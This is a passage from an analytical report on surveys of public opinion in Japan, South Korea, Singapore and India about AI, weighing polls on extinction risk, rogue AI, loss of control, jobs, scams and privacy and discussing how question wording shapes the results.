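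South Koreans' feelings about AI products hardly changed while this happened. Between 2024 and 2026, nervousness stayed at 40% and excitement went from 73% to 74%. Nearly 40% of online adults must have started using AI in those two years. If starting to use it had made people 20 points less likely to be nervous, national nervousness should have fallen by almost 8 points, a drop that would probably have shown up even in a sample of 500. Either using AI has a smaller effect than that, or something else, such as news about job losses, made South Koreans more nervous at the same time.

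In India, AI use and nervousness about AI both rose between 2024 and 2025. This counts against the idea that Indians would stop worrying about AI once they got used to it. It does not show that using AI makes people nervous, because Ipsos does not follow the same people from year to year and many other things changed.

The tasks people use AI for may explain why their feelings about it have changed so little with more use. S&P Global found that the most common use in India was writing or editing emails, CVs and reports (64% of users), while in South Korea it was looking things up (61%). About a quarter of users in each country used AI for companionship. People can learn from these uses whether a chatbot is useful and how often it makes mistakes, but they learn little about whether a much more powerful system could escape human control.

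## Surveys that ask about extinction and loss of control

A few cross-national polls have asked directly about AI's worst dangers. The survey with the most questions on the subject is one that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned from Deltapoll, a British polling company, in October 2023.

### The Deltapoll survey of nine countries

Deltapoll surveyed 1,137 adults in Japan, 1,134 in Singapore and 1,142 in South Korea, and similar numbers in Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. It ran the surveys online between 9 and 13 October and weighted each sample to represent the country's adults.

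The British government was about to host the AI Safety Summit and set up an institute to test AI models, so it had an interest in finding public support for testing. That interest may have influenced the choice of questions, but it does not explain why agreement varied between countries.

| Statement or proposal, October 2023 | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | South Korea, 56% | Germany, 40% |
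| Independent experts should test powerful AI for safety | Singapore and the United Kingdom, 76% | Japan, 59% |
| A government-backed institute should evaluate powerful AI | Italy, 65% | Japan, 51% |

South Koreans were the most likely of the nine publics to agree that reducing extinction risk should be a global priority. Agreement was 16 points higher in South Korea than in Germany, with a margin of error of about 4 points for the difference. Japan and Singapore were between the two.

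No more than 13% disagreed in any of the nine countries, so at least three people agreed for every one who disagreed in each country, and at least four did in South Korea. But at least 31% of South Koreans and 47% of Germans neither agreed nor disagreed, or gave no opinion.

Deltapoll also asked about cyberattacks carried out with AI, biological weapons designed with it, and humans losing control of it. In nearly all the countries, more than half of respondents were worried about these dangers. The summary from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation does not list the exceptions, so the finding may not hold for all three Asian countries.

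People may worry more readily about losing control of AI than about extinction. In the Ready Research database, agreement averages 62% for questions on concern about superintelligence and loss of control, and 49% for questions on extinction or catastrophe. These averages combine differently worded questions, so the gap is only a rough indication.

When Deltapoll asked people to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, the largest group in South Korea, Singapore and Italy saw more benefits, while the largest group in the five other Western countries and Japan saw more risks. These groups were not necessarily majorities. The Japanese result depends partly on wording. In the AI Monitor a few months earlier, 52% of Japanese respondents had agreed that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks.

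South Korea therefore combined a favourable view of AI with the strongest support for making extinction risk a global priority. In the 2023 AI Monitor, 76% of South Koreans were excited about AI products. Since 56% agreed with the extinction statement, at least 32% must have held both views if both samples represent the country (76 + 56 − 100). By the same arithmetic, at least 41% of Singaporeans were both excited about AI products and in favour of having independent experts test powerful AI (65 + 76 − 100). Sampling error could lower these minimums by several points, but not to zero.

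Japanese respondents gave the least support to both testing proposals, even though they leaned towards seeing more risks than benefits. People with no firm opinion also lower the share who agree, so this result does not show that the Japanese opposed testing.

### What people agreed to

The extinction statement closely follows a one-sentence declaration that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Many AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. People with very different views of the danger can agree with such a short sentence, so it suits a declaration but is less useful as a survey question.

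The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation quotes the statement as "mitigating the risk of extinction should be a global priority", without the words "from AI". Because the survey was about AI, most respondents probably took it to mean extinction from AI. Anyone who agreed without reading it that way was agreeing that the world should try to prevent human extinction in general, which is hard to oppose.

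The statement also assumes that there is a risk to reduce. Respondents who think AI could never kill everyone have no obvious answer, because disagreeing might seem to mean that extinction doesn't matter, and agreeing means supporting action against a danger they don't believe in. The share of people who dismiss the risk could therefore be higher than the share who disagreed, which was at most 13% in any country.

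The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may have increased agreement as well. In October 2023 the Covid-19 pandemic was recent, and South Koreans live next to a nuclear-armed state. But Japan is also within range of North Korean missiles, and agreement there was no higher than in South Korea. Only an experiment that omitted the comparison for some respondents could measure its effect.

Agreement is also weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is. The 56% who agreed may include both people who put the chance at one in a thousand and people who put it at 50%. Even a one in a thousand chance is an expected loss of 8 million lives in a world of 8 billion, which is reason enough to want governments to act.

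Finally, the statement raises a danger that respondents may never have considered. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, used an open question to ask people for three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI (Rethink Priorities, 2024). Perhaps few South Koreans would have mentioned it either, even though 56% agreed with Deltapoll's statement.

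The South Korean result is good evidence that people there care whether policy aims to reduce extinction risk, even though they are enthusiastic about AI.

### How likely people think a rogue AI is

Ipsos' *Predictions 2025 Report* (2024) comes closer to measuring perceived likelihood and covers all four countries. Between 25 October and 8 November 2024, Ipsos surveyed 23,721 online adults in 33 countries about what they expected in the year ahead. One possible event was "a rogue artificial intelligence program that can't be shut down" causing "significant havoc". The last column of the table is the 2024 figure minus the change that Ipsos reports.

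| Country | Likely, 2024 | Unlikely, 2024 | Neither answer, 2024 | Likely, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 53% | 35% | 12% | 52% |
| Singapore | 36% | 47% | 17% | 43% |
| South Korea | 35% | 51% | 14% | 38% |
| Japan | 21% | 52% | 27% | 23% |
| Average of all countries | 35% | 48% | 17% | 35% |

South Koreans and Singaporeans were about as likely to expect a rogue AI as the average respondent and as Americans, at 34%. Only Malaysia and Indonesia had higher figures than India. Enthusiasm for AI products in India and South Korea does not seem to come from thinking that AI could not get out of hand, since that belief should have made their figures unusually low.

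Only Poland and Hungary had lower figures than Japan, but the share of Japanese who thought a rogue AI was "unlikely" to appear was not unusually high. It was 52%, compared with 51% in South Korea. The difference is that 27% of the Japanese chose neither answer, about twice the South Korean share. A similar reluctance to take a side may help explain why Japan had the lowest support for testing in Deltapoll's survey.

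Greater comfort with machines does not by itself explain Japan's low figure. Bautista and colleagues found that people in both Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable than others with driverless cars and robotic surgery, but South Koreans were 14 points more likely than the Japanese to expect a rogue AI.

"Significant havoc" is much milder than extinction and could mean a few days of disruption to banks and airports. Ipsos was surprised that fear of a rogue AI had not risen since the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update disabled computers around the world. The outage did not involve AI escaping control, but some respondents may have had that kind of disruption in mind.

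The short time frame pushes answers in the opposite direction, toward "unlikely". Someone who expects AI to escape human control in the 2030s should say that it is unlikely to happen next year. The 51% of South Koreans who answered "unlikely" may therefore include people who fear a catastrophe later. The exact wording of the question is also somewhat uncertain, because the report describes the havoc as occurring in the respondent's own country in one place and "globally" in another.

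### Comparing the rogue AI with asteroids and aliens

The same survey included other unlikely events, which help show how much people's answers depended on the event. The table lists the share of respondents who considered each one likely.

| Event | India | Singapore | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average global temperatures will increase | 59% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| Nuclear weapons will be used in a conflict | 55% | 50% | 40% | 34% |
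| A virus will cause a new global pandemic | 54% | 49% | 56% | 32% |
| A rogue AI will cause significant havoc | 53% | 36% | 35% | 21% |
| Aliens will visit Earth | 53% | 17% | 14% | 9% |
| An asteroid will hit the Earth | 51% | 22% | 16% | 9% |

Indian respondents were as likely to expect a visit from aliens as a rogue AI. All six Indian figures are between 51% and 59%, as are the shares who expected the wars in Ukraine (51%) and the Middle East (55%) to end in 2025. If about half of the sample answers "likely" whatever the event, the 53% figure for a rogue AI is almost no evidence of what Indians think of AI.

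Indians were the least likely of all 33 publics to expect higher temperatures, so a habit of agreeing with everything cannot fully explain this pattern. Many Indian respondents may have had no clear view on these events, or answered quickly without distinguishing between them.

Ipsos may also have surveyed India differently. For the next edition, in autumn 2025, it used a separate platform, IndiaBus, in India and its usual online platform in the other countries. If it did the same in 2024, the change in method could explain some of the difference between India and the other three countries.

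People in the other three countries distinguished clearly between the events. South Koreans considered a rogue AI almost as likely as the use of nuclear weapons and more than twice as likely as an asteroid strike. They were also the most likely of the four publics to expect a new pandemic, so the mention of pandemics in Deltapoll's statement may have especially influenced their answers.

The asteroid question can be used to adjust roughly for people who call almost any event likely. Subtracting the asteroid figure from the rogue AI figure leaves 19 points in South Korea, 14 in Singapore, 12 in Japan and 2 in India, compared with 15 in the United States. The adjustment is imperfect because small asteroids do hit the Earth, so a well-informed person could truthfully answer "likely". Still, the adjusted figures show no sign that South Koreans or Singaporeans take a rogue AI less seriously than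 Americans do, and the adjustment brings Japan much closer to the others.

The share of people who expected a rogue AI averaged 27% across countries in both 2021 and 2022, then 35% in both 2023 and 2024. Nervousness in the AI Monitor rose at about the same time. Singapore's 7-point fall between 2023 and 2024 is barely larger than sampling error could explain if Ipsos interviewed about 500 people there each year, as it did for the AI Monitor in 2025.

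Fear of job losses in Singapore has since grown. In late 2024, 67% of Singaporeans thought AI would probably lead to many job losses in their country. A year later, Ipsos (2025) found that 76% did, tied with Indonesia for the highest of 30 countries. Japan had the lowest share, at 46%. A newer figure on rogue AI is still needed, because fear of losing jobs to AI can grow without more people fearing a loss of control.

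### AI compared with the world's other problems

Deltapoll's respondents could call extinction risk a priority without ranking it above anything else. In July and August 2023, the research firm GlobeScan asked 29,565 people in 31 countries and territories, including all four discussed here, how serious various global challenges were. *Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* reports that 64% called climate change very serious, compared with 26% for AI.

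GlobeScan presents this as evidence that the public rejects the view of some technology leaders that AI is a greater threat to humanity than climate change. The figures only partly support that claim, because people rated each problem separately and the question was about AI in general, so they may have been thinking of job losses or false information. A person can also consider climate change more serious today and AI more likely to cause extinction.

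In Deltapoll's survey, a few weeks after GlobeScan's, at least 40% of respondents in every country agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. Only about a quarter of GlobeScan's respondents considered AI a very serious challenge. The surveys covered different sets of countries, but the contrast suggests that many people agree extinction risk should be a priority without counting AI among the world's worst problems.

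In 2026, Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Japan and Singapore. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, Zhang and Johnson report, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Concern may well have grown since GlobeScan's survey, but the questions are too different to show by how much.

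Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns in the Public First poll, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Scenarios in which AI "takes control" were a major source of anxiety for many respondents. If people raised these scenarios themselves, the danger must come to mind fairly easily, but if they chose them from a list, the result shows only that the idea worries people once someone mentions it.

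These results combine all 15 countries, so they cannot show whether concern about AI is common in India, Japan or Singapore. One country has little effect on the average. For example, if each country counted equally, the overall figure could be 34% even if nobody in India ranked AI as a top concern, as long as an average of just over 36% did in the other 14 countries.

Public First has asked people every year since 2024 whether AI will make things better or worse for themselves, for society and for the next generation. In *People around the world see a winner on AI*, published in POLITICO, Dahlkamp (2026) describes a widespread and persistent belief in India and Singapore that AI will benefit society. In 2026, only Nigeria and Vietnam had a larger net share of people who expected a positive effect than India did.

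People in wealthy countries were generally the most pessimistic, but Singapore is an exception. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* also describes Asian and emerging markets as far more optimistic than the West, but gives no separate figure for Japan. Neither the better-or-worse question nor the World Risk Poll's question on help and harm can measure fear of a small chance of disaster.

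### Why the evidence on India is the weakest

India matters most to the claim that optimistic Asian publics discount extinction risk, because Indians were the most excited about AI of the four publics in the AI Monitor. But India also has the least direct evidence. Deltapoll did not survey it, and the GlobeScan and Public First figures on AI as a concern combine it with many other countries. There is a national figure for rogue AI, which 53% of Indians expected, but almost as many expected an asteroid to hit the Earth.

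Among surveys that covered India, Google's autumn 2025 poll came closest to asking about extinction, with a question about the destruction of humanity by 2050. Like the Ipsos predictions survey, it did not use a probability sample. The 2021 World Risk Poll and Pew's 2025 survey selected Indians at random, but neither asked about extinction or loss of control.

Other large surveys also included Indians but did not fill this gap. In October and November 2023, at about the same time as Deltapoll's fieldwork, University of Toronto researchers surveyed more than 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, including India and Japan. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI* reports particularly positive feelings about AI in India. The institute lists safety, regulation, jobs, driverless cars and deepfakes among the survey's main topics,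 but not extinction.

Indians who know more about AI also seem to worry more about it. The research company Forrester compared people in India's large cities with those in Singapore and Australia. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* reports that 45% of the urban Indians thought AI was biased, and that such concerns were stronger among those who knew more about AI. Forrester's explanation is that understanding how AI works makes people more aware of its risks. But bias is a very different problem from extinction, and people in villages may have different views from those in large cities.

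The large international polls published in 2026 have not settled how people in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India view the risk of extinction or loss of control from AI. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 45,658 people in 37 countries, including all four, between 8 February and 13 May. Lippert's report on AI has chapters on awareness, young people, concern in high-income countries and trust in foreign powers to regulate AI, but none on extinction or loss of control. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, also covers general feelings, reporting that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries in Gallup's latest survey.

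To find out whether Indians consider extinction from AI improbable, a pollster would need to ask how likely it is over a stated period, such as the next 50 years. The poll should include a "don't know" option, since 35% of Indians had heard nothing about AI in early 2025. It should also ask about an event that almost nobody has reason to expect, for comparison. Without the questions about aliens and asteroids, the 53% result would have looked like widespread fear of a rogue AI.

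## National and city polls in the four countries

Polls designed for one country can include more questions about AI than most international polls do, and these questions show which dangers local pollsters have in mind. In Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, the dangers are mostly fraud, loss of privacy, false information and unemployment. A 2023 South Korean poll also included a question about whether an aggressive AI could physically threaten people, which is the closest any of the polls below comes to covering a catastrophe.

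### Japan: low use and the "pessimism" explanation

Most Japanese people do not use generative AI. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveyed people in four countries between November 2024 and March 2025. According to Koiwai (小岩井, 2026), 26.7% of Japanese respondents had used a generative AI service, compared with 59.2% of Germans, 68.8% of Americans and 81.2% of Chinese. More than a year later, 30.8% of respondents in Jiji Press' *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (2026) said they used generative AI. Both figures are well below the 46% in Google's online survey, which may have counted a wider range of AI tools.

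In the Jiji poll, which was about communication, 24.9% of respondents believed that more advanced AI would replace their friends and family, and 65.1% did not. Between 29% and 33% believed it in every age group under 60, so older people must have been much less likely to. Many Japanese evidently expect AI to change their lives profoundly, but the answers do not show whether they welcome or dread this.

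Concerns among generative AI users surveyed by Japan's Cabinet Office included the spread of false information. In March 2026, a member of a government panel on AI and consumer problems presented material describing large language models as black boxes, because nobody can interpret the numbers inside them as they produce an answer. That problem is more closely related to losing control of AI than false information is, but an expert raised it, not the public.

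In *人工知能の開発・利用に関するリスク認知調査*, a study of how the Japanese perceive AI's risks, Tanibe (2026) found strong concern about unforeseen risks and relatively little about the use of data to train AI. People who pictured AI as following rules were more concerned about unforeseen risks. They may have been thinking of a machine that fails in a situation its designers did not plan for, rather than AI pursuing its own goals.

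The Sasakawa Peace Foundation proposes three causes of Japanese pessimism about AI: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in authorities, and low use of AI combined with concerns about it.

The economic explanation rests partly on research linking people's fear of losing their jobs to AI with more negative views of the technology. One study the Foundation cites found that this fear was greater among younger Japanese workers and those on non-standard contracts. Economic worries may therefore explain why some Japanese people are more negative than others, but they explain the views of the country as a whole less well, because only 12% of Japanese respondents in Google's survey expected AI to harm the economy, the lowest share in any country.

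The Foundation's second argument is that people who distrust the government and large companies come to distrust the technologies those institutions promote. It cites Japan's "My Number" identity card, which the government promoted despite persistent public criticism. This argument fits the Melbourne study better than the first, since only 23% of Japanese respondents considered AI safeguards adequate. But distrust does not always prevent enthusiasm, since many South Koreans are excited about AI products even though they do not trust companies with their data.

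The third explanation best fits the low nervousness and low excitement in the AI Monitor. Among Japanese people who did not use generative AI, about 40% said it was not necessary in their lives, and a similar share said they did not know how to use it. These answers suggest indifference or unfamiliarity more than fear. The Foundation recognises that opinion may also affect use, because people who dislike AI have less reason to try it. It hopes more practical experience will improve opinion, but excitement in the AI Monitor barely changed between 2025 and 2026, while use of ChatGPT and Gemini grew quickly.

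It lists concerns about privacy, unreliable information, copyright, jobs and students' thinking skills, but not about extinction or loss of control. It also cites the Kyodo News poll of April 2023, in which nearly 70% wanted regulation of AI development. This is compatible with the Japanese preference for innovation in Google's survey, since people can want rules for how companies develop AI without wanting to shield existing industries from it.

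### South Korea: hope, fear and an aggressive AI

Hankook Research's *인공지능에 대한 인식과 전망* (2024) reports its web survey of 1,000 South Korean adults from 10 to 13 November 2023, a month after Deltapoll's survey on extinction risk. Respondents said whether they agreed with eleven statements about AI's effects on society. In total, 79% agreed that "if AI has aggressive tendencies, a physical threat will be possible", including 31% who strongly agreed, while 15% disagreed and 6% did not know.

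Because the statement begins with "if", someone who thinks AI will never be aggressive can still agree that an aggressive AI could hurt people. A physical threat could also mean one dangerous robot, so the 79% who agreed do not necessarily all fear a catastrophe.

A separate question asked which problem society should prepare for first. The table compares the answers with agreement that each problem could arise.

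| Problem, South Korea, November 2023 | Agree | Prepare for this first |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and invasion of privacy | 87% | 20% |
| AI replacing human labour | 85% | 32% |
| Disputes over who made a work | 83% | 9% |
| Greater inequality | 80% | 9% |
| Physical threat from an aggressive AI | 79% | 17% |
| Bias, discrimination and hatred | 73% | 7% |
| Environmental damage | 63% | 5% |

The physical threat ranked fifth by agreement but third by priority. About one in six South Koreans chose it over jobs, hacking and every other problem on the list. Because people could choose only one problem, this result is better evidence of priorities than the 56% agreement with Deltapoll's statement on extinction risk. However, the list covered only AI's dangers, so the result doesn't show how people rank them against problems such as war or climate change.

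Older people took the danger more seriously. Among those aged 60 and over, 85% agreed that an aggressive AI could be a physical threat, compared with 61% of those under 30. The older group was also more likely to put this problem first (21%, compared with 7%).

In the same survey, 76% viewed a future with widespread AI positively and 24% negatively. Since 79% agreed that an aggressive AI could be a physical threat, at least 55% of the sample must have agreed with this while viewing that future positively (79 + 76 − 100). That is at least 72% of those with a positive view. Unlike the earlier minimums for South Korea, this one comes from a single poll.

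Hankook Research also asked what South Korea most needed to do to prepare for AI. The most common answer was a law to regulate it (35%), followed by education (21%). Only 11% chose further development of the technology. The preference for innovation in Google's survey therefore does not mean that South Koreans see little need for regulation.

For its newer poll, described in *2025년 인공지능 인식조사* (2025), Hankook Research surveyed 1,000 adults online from 27 to 30 June 2025. Respondents rated how strongly they felt each of six emotions about "recent advances in AI technology". Some 82% felt curiosity, 79% anticipation, 63% suspicion, 60% fear, 47% friendliness and 37% hostility. At least 39% must have felt both anticipation and fear.

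In the AI Monitor a few months earlier, only 40% of South Koreans said AI products made them nervous. One likely reason for the difference is that Hankook Research asked about the advance of the technology, which brings to mind what AI might become, while Ipsos asked about products and services. The answer options probably mattered too. Hankook Research offered no neutral answer, and its detailed tables show that 48% felt fear "to some extent" and only 12% felt it "very much".

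Fear was less common among people under 30 (46%) than among those in their fifties or aged 70 and over (66%). Hankook Research suggests that young people are less afraid because they use AI more. But young people were also the most likely to notice AI's progress in their daily lives, and people who noticed it were more likely to be afraid (62%) than those who did not (53%). Other differences between the generations may therefore matter more than experience with AI.

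In the 2025 poll, 77% agreed that AI would make invasion of privacy a bigger problem, 68% that it would widen the gap between rich and poor, and 59% that it would weaken human abilities. These were the poll's only statements about harm. None was about AI attacking people or escaping control, so the poll cannot show whether concern about an aggressive AI had changed since 2023.

The survey did repeat a question about whether South Korea was well prepared for problems caused by AI. The share who said it was rose from 12% in 2023 to 23% in 2025, and the share who said it was not fell from 57% to 50%. The Melbourne study also found growing confidence in AI safeguards, though most South Koreans remained unconvinced in both surveys.

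Other South Korean polls are mainly about misuse and malfunction. In a science ministry survey of 765 people, conducted online in June and July 2024, 18.5% named malfunctions and other technical errors as a potential risk and 18.3% named malicious use, according to Daum's *Six out of 10 Koreans believe AI brings more benefits than risks*. *Over 80% of South Koreans Fear AI-Powered Online Abuse and Deepfakes* (2026) reports widespread concern about AI-based abuse among teenagers and adults. Hankook Research's *AI 생성 이미지·영상 인식조사* (2026) found that 73% of people in their twenties thought they could recognise AI-made images, but that people of all ages had trouble doing so.

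Fear of losing one's job is also common. In June 2025, S&P Global asked 1,000 adult internet users in each of South Korea, India and China whether they agreed that "I am afraid that Artificial Intelligence (AI) could someday eliminate my job". S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that 67% of South Koreans and 68% of Indians agreed, compared with 47% of Chinese and 45% of Americans, whom the company had surveyed in March. The words "could someday" make the statement easy to agree with, but the wording was the same in every country.

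South Koreans were therefore much more likely than Americans to fear for their own jobs, although Pew found that Americans were about three times as likely to be mainly concerned about AI. In Hankook Research's 2023 poll, 78% of working South Koreans thought AI might replace them in their jobs, but they did not have to say whether this frightened them.

### Singapore: scams, hacking and telling what is real

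*Navigating Public Opinion on AI in Singapore* (Sagun Trajano, Seet and colleagues, 2025) reports an online panel survey of 1,014 residents aged 21 and over. The researchers completed it in May 2024 for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, a Singaporean graduate school and research institute. Respondents listed in their own words how they thought AI would be used to cause harm.

Of the 1,016 answers, 46.3% were about scams, cybercrime and other cybersecurity threats, and 33.3% were about social harms such as overreliance, job losses and misinformation. The rest were about compromised AI systems (7.6%), military use (6.8%), weak regulation or ethics (2.4%), academic misconduct (2.2%) and authoritarian abuse (1.6%). Extinction and loss of control were not common enough to have their own category. The question's wording may partly explain this, because asking how AI will be "used"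 to cause harm suggests misuse by people. Someone who feared that AI would act on its own might not have thought to mention it.

About 65% agreed that AI would be used for good and 51% that it would be used to cause harm, so at least 16% agreed with both. Sagun Trajano and colleagues suggest that fear probably comes from a lack of knowledge about AI. Their results partly contradict this, because education was the strongest predictor of recognising that AI could cause harm, and people with advanced degrees were more aware of it. However, people who were more familiar with AI did have more trust that it would operate ethically. Education may make people more aware of what criminals could do with AI, while regular use may make them more comfortable with the tools.

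A newer survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY covered 18,152 people in 23 markets, including 502 in Singapore. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) reports respondents' worries.

| Worry, 2026 | Singapore | All 23 markets |
|---|---|---|
| Being unable to tell what is real and what AI generated | 79% | 73% |
| Hacking or breaches of AI systems | 76% | 66% |
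| Organisations not holding themselves accountable for negative uses of AI | 71% | 59% |
| Organisations failing to protect the privacy of personal data | 70% | 62% |

Singaporeans were more worried than average about all four. EY filled quotas rather than sampling randomly, but the gaps are larger than the margin of error for a random sample of 502 people, which is at most about 4 points. Google's survey also found high concern in Singapore. EY advises organisations on adopting AI, and the worries it highlights are ones that better security and management could reduce.

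Despite these worries, 84% of Singaporeans had used AI in the previous six months, and 15% had used AI systems that act without human intervention. EY also mentions concern about control across the 23 markets but gives no figure for it in its Singapore announcement.

### India: a serious threat and a useful tool

In a 2025 survey, Forrester asked people in Australia, Singapore and large Indian cities whether AI posed a serious threat to society. Outlook Business reports that more than 4,500 people took part, about 1,500 of them in India. All were online adults, according to CIO&Leader, whose figures on knowledge are in the first row of the table.

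| Forrester, 2025 | Indian cities | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable about AI | 63% | 18% | 26% |
| AI poses a serious threat to society | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| Willing to share personal data to improve AI | 46% | 13% | 18% |
| Trust AI translation tools | 64% | 27% | 38% |

Indians were the most likely to call AI a serious threat to society, and the most willing to trust its translations and give it their data. The 17-point gap between India and Singapore is far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. A Forrester study cited by CMOtech Asia puts Singapore's figure even lower, at 24%.

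The result suggests that Indians can be optimistic about AI and still see danger in it. In the 2026 AI Monitor, which also surveyed well-off internet users in India, 79% were excited about AI products. If both samples represented the same group, the 79% who were excited and the 45% who considered AI a serious threat to society must overlap by at least 24% of the group (79 + 45 − 100). Opinion may have changed in the months between the surveys, but the two attitudes clearly overlap to some extent.

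"Serious threat to society" is close in meaning to catastrophic risk, but respondents may have had smaller harms in mind. Entrepreneur reports that 73% of Indian respondents worried about online scams, 67% about identity theft and 66% about deepfakes. Outlook Business also lists fake news and violent content as concerns, but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

Many people who worried about scams did not call AI a serious threat. In India, 73% of the sample worried about scams and 45% called AI a serious threat, so at least 28% worried about scams without calling AI a serious threat. In Singapore, the figures were 74% and 28%, so the share was at least 46%. Singaporeans are thus very worried about particular crimes such as scams but relatively unlikely to see AI as a danger to society as a whole.

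Forrester says that knowing more about AI makes people more aware of its risks, but its analyst Vasupradha Srinivasan attributes the unease to a partial understanding of AI. These views are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if people with some knowledge worry more than novices or experts. The published figures do not separate these groups. Knowledge does not explain the differences between countries either, since Australians knew less about AI than Singaporeans and were more likely to see it as a serious threat.

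Bizz Buzz's *India tops APac in AI adoption* (2025) reports that 66% of Indian respondents who were knowledgeable about AI trusted the information it provides, or about 42% of the whole Indian sample.

In S&P Global's survey, 32% of Indians strongly agreed that they were afraid AI could someday eliminate their job, more than twice the share in South Korea, China or the United States. Over 70% of Indians aged 18 to 44 agreed at least somewhat. S&P Global suggests that the fear may be so common because many Indians work in software and call centres, where AI could automate much of the work.

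## Open-ended answers and guided dialogues

In most of these polls, respondents react to a danger named in the question. Open questions better show which dangers are already on people's minds, because respondents have to think of the dangers themselves. Some of those who described AI taking control to Public First may have thought of it unprompted.

What people leave out is harder to interpret, because they usually give only one or two answers. If 40% of the public feared losing control of AI but only one in five of those people mentioned it, the poll would record that fear in only 8% of respondents.

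Researchers also have to sort open-ended answers before they can count them. They draw up a list of categories, called codes, and coders read each answer and give it one or more codes.

### First associations with AI in 2019

In July 2019, Google and Ipsos surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries through online panels, including 1,000 in South Korea and 1,500 in India. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports what people wrote when asked "what feelings or emotions come to mind" on hearing the phrase "artificial intelligence". The survey did not define AI.

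Coders read the answers in their original languages and labeled them with 92 codes, such as "useful", "skeptical" and "AI takes over". The researchers then sorted 44 of the codes into four groups: exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic. The futuristic group covered any mention of the future, advanced technology or science fiction, whether hopeful or fearful. An answer that called AI both helpful and concerning belonged to two groups, so the rows in the table add up to more than 100%. "None" covers answers outside all four groups, such as "computer" or "surprise".

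| Answers in 2019 | Exciting | Useful | Worrying | Futuristic | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 36% | 18% | 9% | 24% | 27% |
| South Korea | 6% | 19% | 14% | 38% | 31% |
| United States | 15% | 7% | 30% | 19% | 42% |
| All eight countries | 19% | 12% | 23% | 24% | 35% |

Of the eight publics, Indians gave the most answers expressing excitement and the fewest expressing worry. South Koreans gave the fewest expressing excitement and the most about usefulness and the future. Many mentioned AI assistants and home automation, which Kelley and colleagues connect with South Koreans' familiarity with advanced technology.

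The 6% who expressed excitement in South Korea is far below the 76% in the 2023 AI Monitor but close to the 11% who picked "excited" from a list in Google's 2025 survey. The form of the question probably matters more here than any change of opinion. It may also explain most of the difference in India, where 9% expressed worry in 2019 but 53% agreed in late 2021 that AI products made them nervous.

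The 2019 survey included a multiple-choice question about AI's long-term effect on society. Among South Koreans who had heard of AI, 23% expected it to be mostly good, 8% expected it to be mostly bad, and 60% said it could be either, depending on what happens, the highest share of any country surveyed. In India, 51% expected it to be mostly good and 26% said it depended. The World Risk Poll did not offer "it depends" as an answer, so some of the 70% of South Koreans who said in 2021 that AI would mostly help may have thought the outcome was still open.

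Across the eight countries, only 49% of the people who gave excited answers expected AI to be mostly good for society.

These results predate ChatGPT by more than three years, so they are a baseline rather than a guide to current opinion. The Indian sample was 70% male, with an average age of 30. Kelley and colleagues warn that members of Indian online panels are especially likely to give answers they consider socially desirable, which may have inflated the optimism measured in India.

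### Worries that Claude users raised

For a week in December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports the answers of 80,508 people in 159 countries, who spoke 70 languages. The interviewer asked what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude then sorted the worries into categories, and one person could raise several.

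The most common worries were unreliable answers (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%), and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Existential risk, which covered extinction and uncontrollable or misaligned AI, was the least common of the 13 main categories at 6.7%, below the 11.7% who complained that AI was too restricted.

The order of the questions may have lowered the figure for existential risk. People who had just described wanting more time with their families would naturally think of everyday obstacles to that. But the question asked about AI's development, so it gave people more opportunity to mention fears about future systems than the Singaporean survey's question, which asked how AI would be "used" to cause harm.

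The table compares regions. The positive shares are 100% minus the share that Anthropic charts as negative.

| Region | Interviews (approximate) | Positive about AI overall | Worried about jobs and the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 10,000 | 65.5% | 21.9% |
| South Asia | 5,000 | 69.2% | 21.5% |
| Southeast Asia | 3,000 | 71.7% | 19.3% |
| North America | 23,000 | 65.5% | 24.6% |

In Anthropic's study, East Asian and North American users were equally positive about AI, although Pew found Americans about three times as likely as South Koreans to be mainly concerned about it. The results probably differ because everyone in Anthropic's study had chosen to use Claude and agreed to talk about AI. Such people are probably more alike across countries than the general public is, so the study may miss differences between countries.

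In South and Southeast Asia, most worries were less common than elsewhere. People there tended to mention practical problems such as unreliability and jobs rather than ones Anthropic classes as abstract, such as existential risk. In South Asia, 17% had no worries, about twice the share in North America. These findings are some of the most direct evidence that extinction risk is rarely on people's minds in the region, at least among Claude users. Anthropic suggests that people in emerging economies tend to see new technology as a way to get ahead, and that many have more immediate economic problems.

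East Asians were less likely than people in any other region to mention weak governance of AI (12%) or surveillance and privacy (7%). They were more likely than average, by at most 2 points, to worry about losing the ability to think for themselves (18%) or losing meaning in life (13%). Anthropic concludes that people in the West worry about who owns and controls AI, while East Asians worry more about its personal effects. The contrast is clearest for surveillance, which 13.1% of all participants mentioned.

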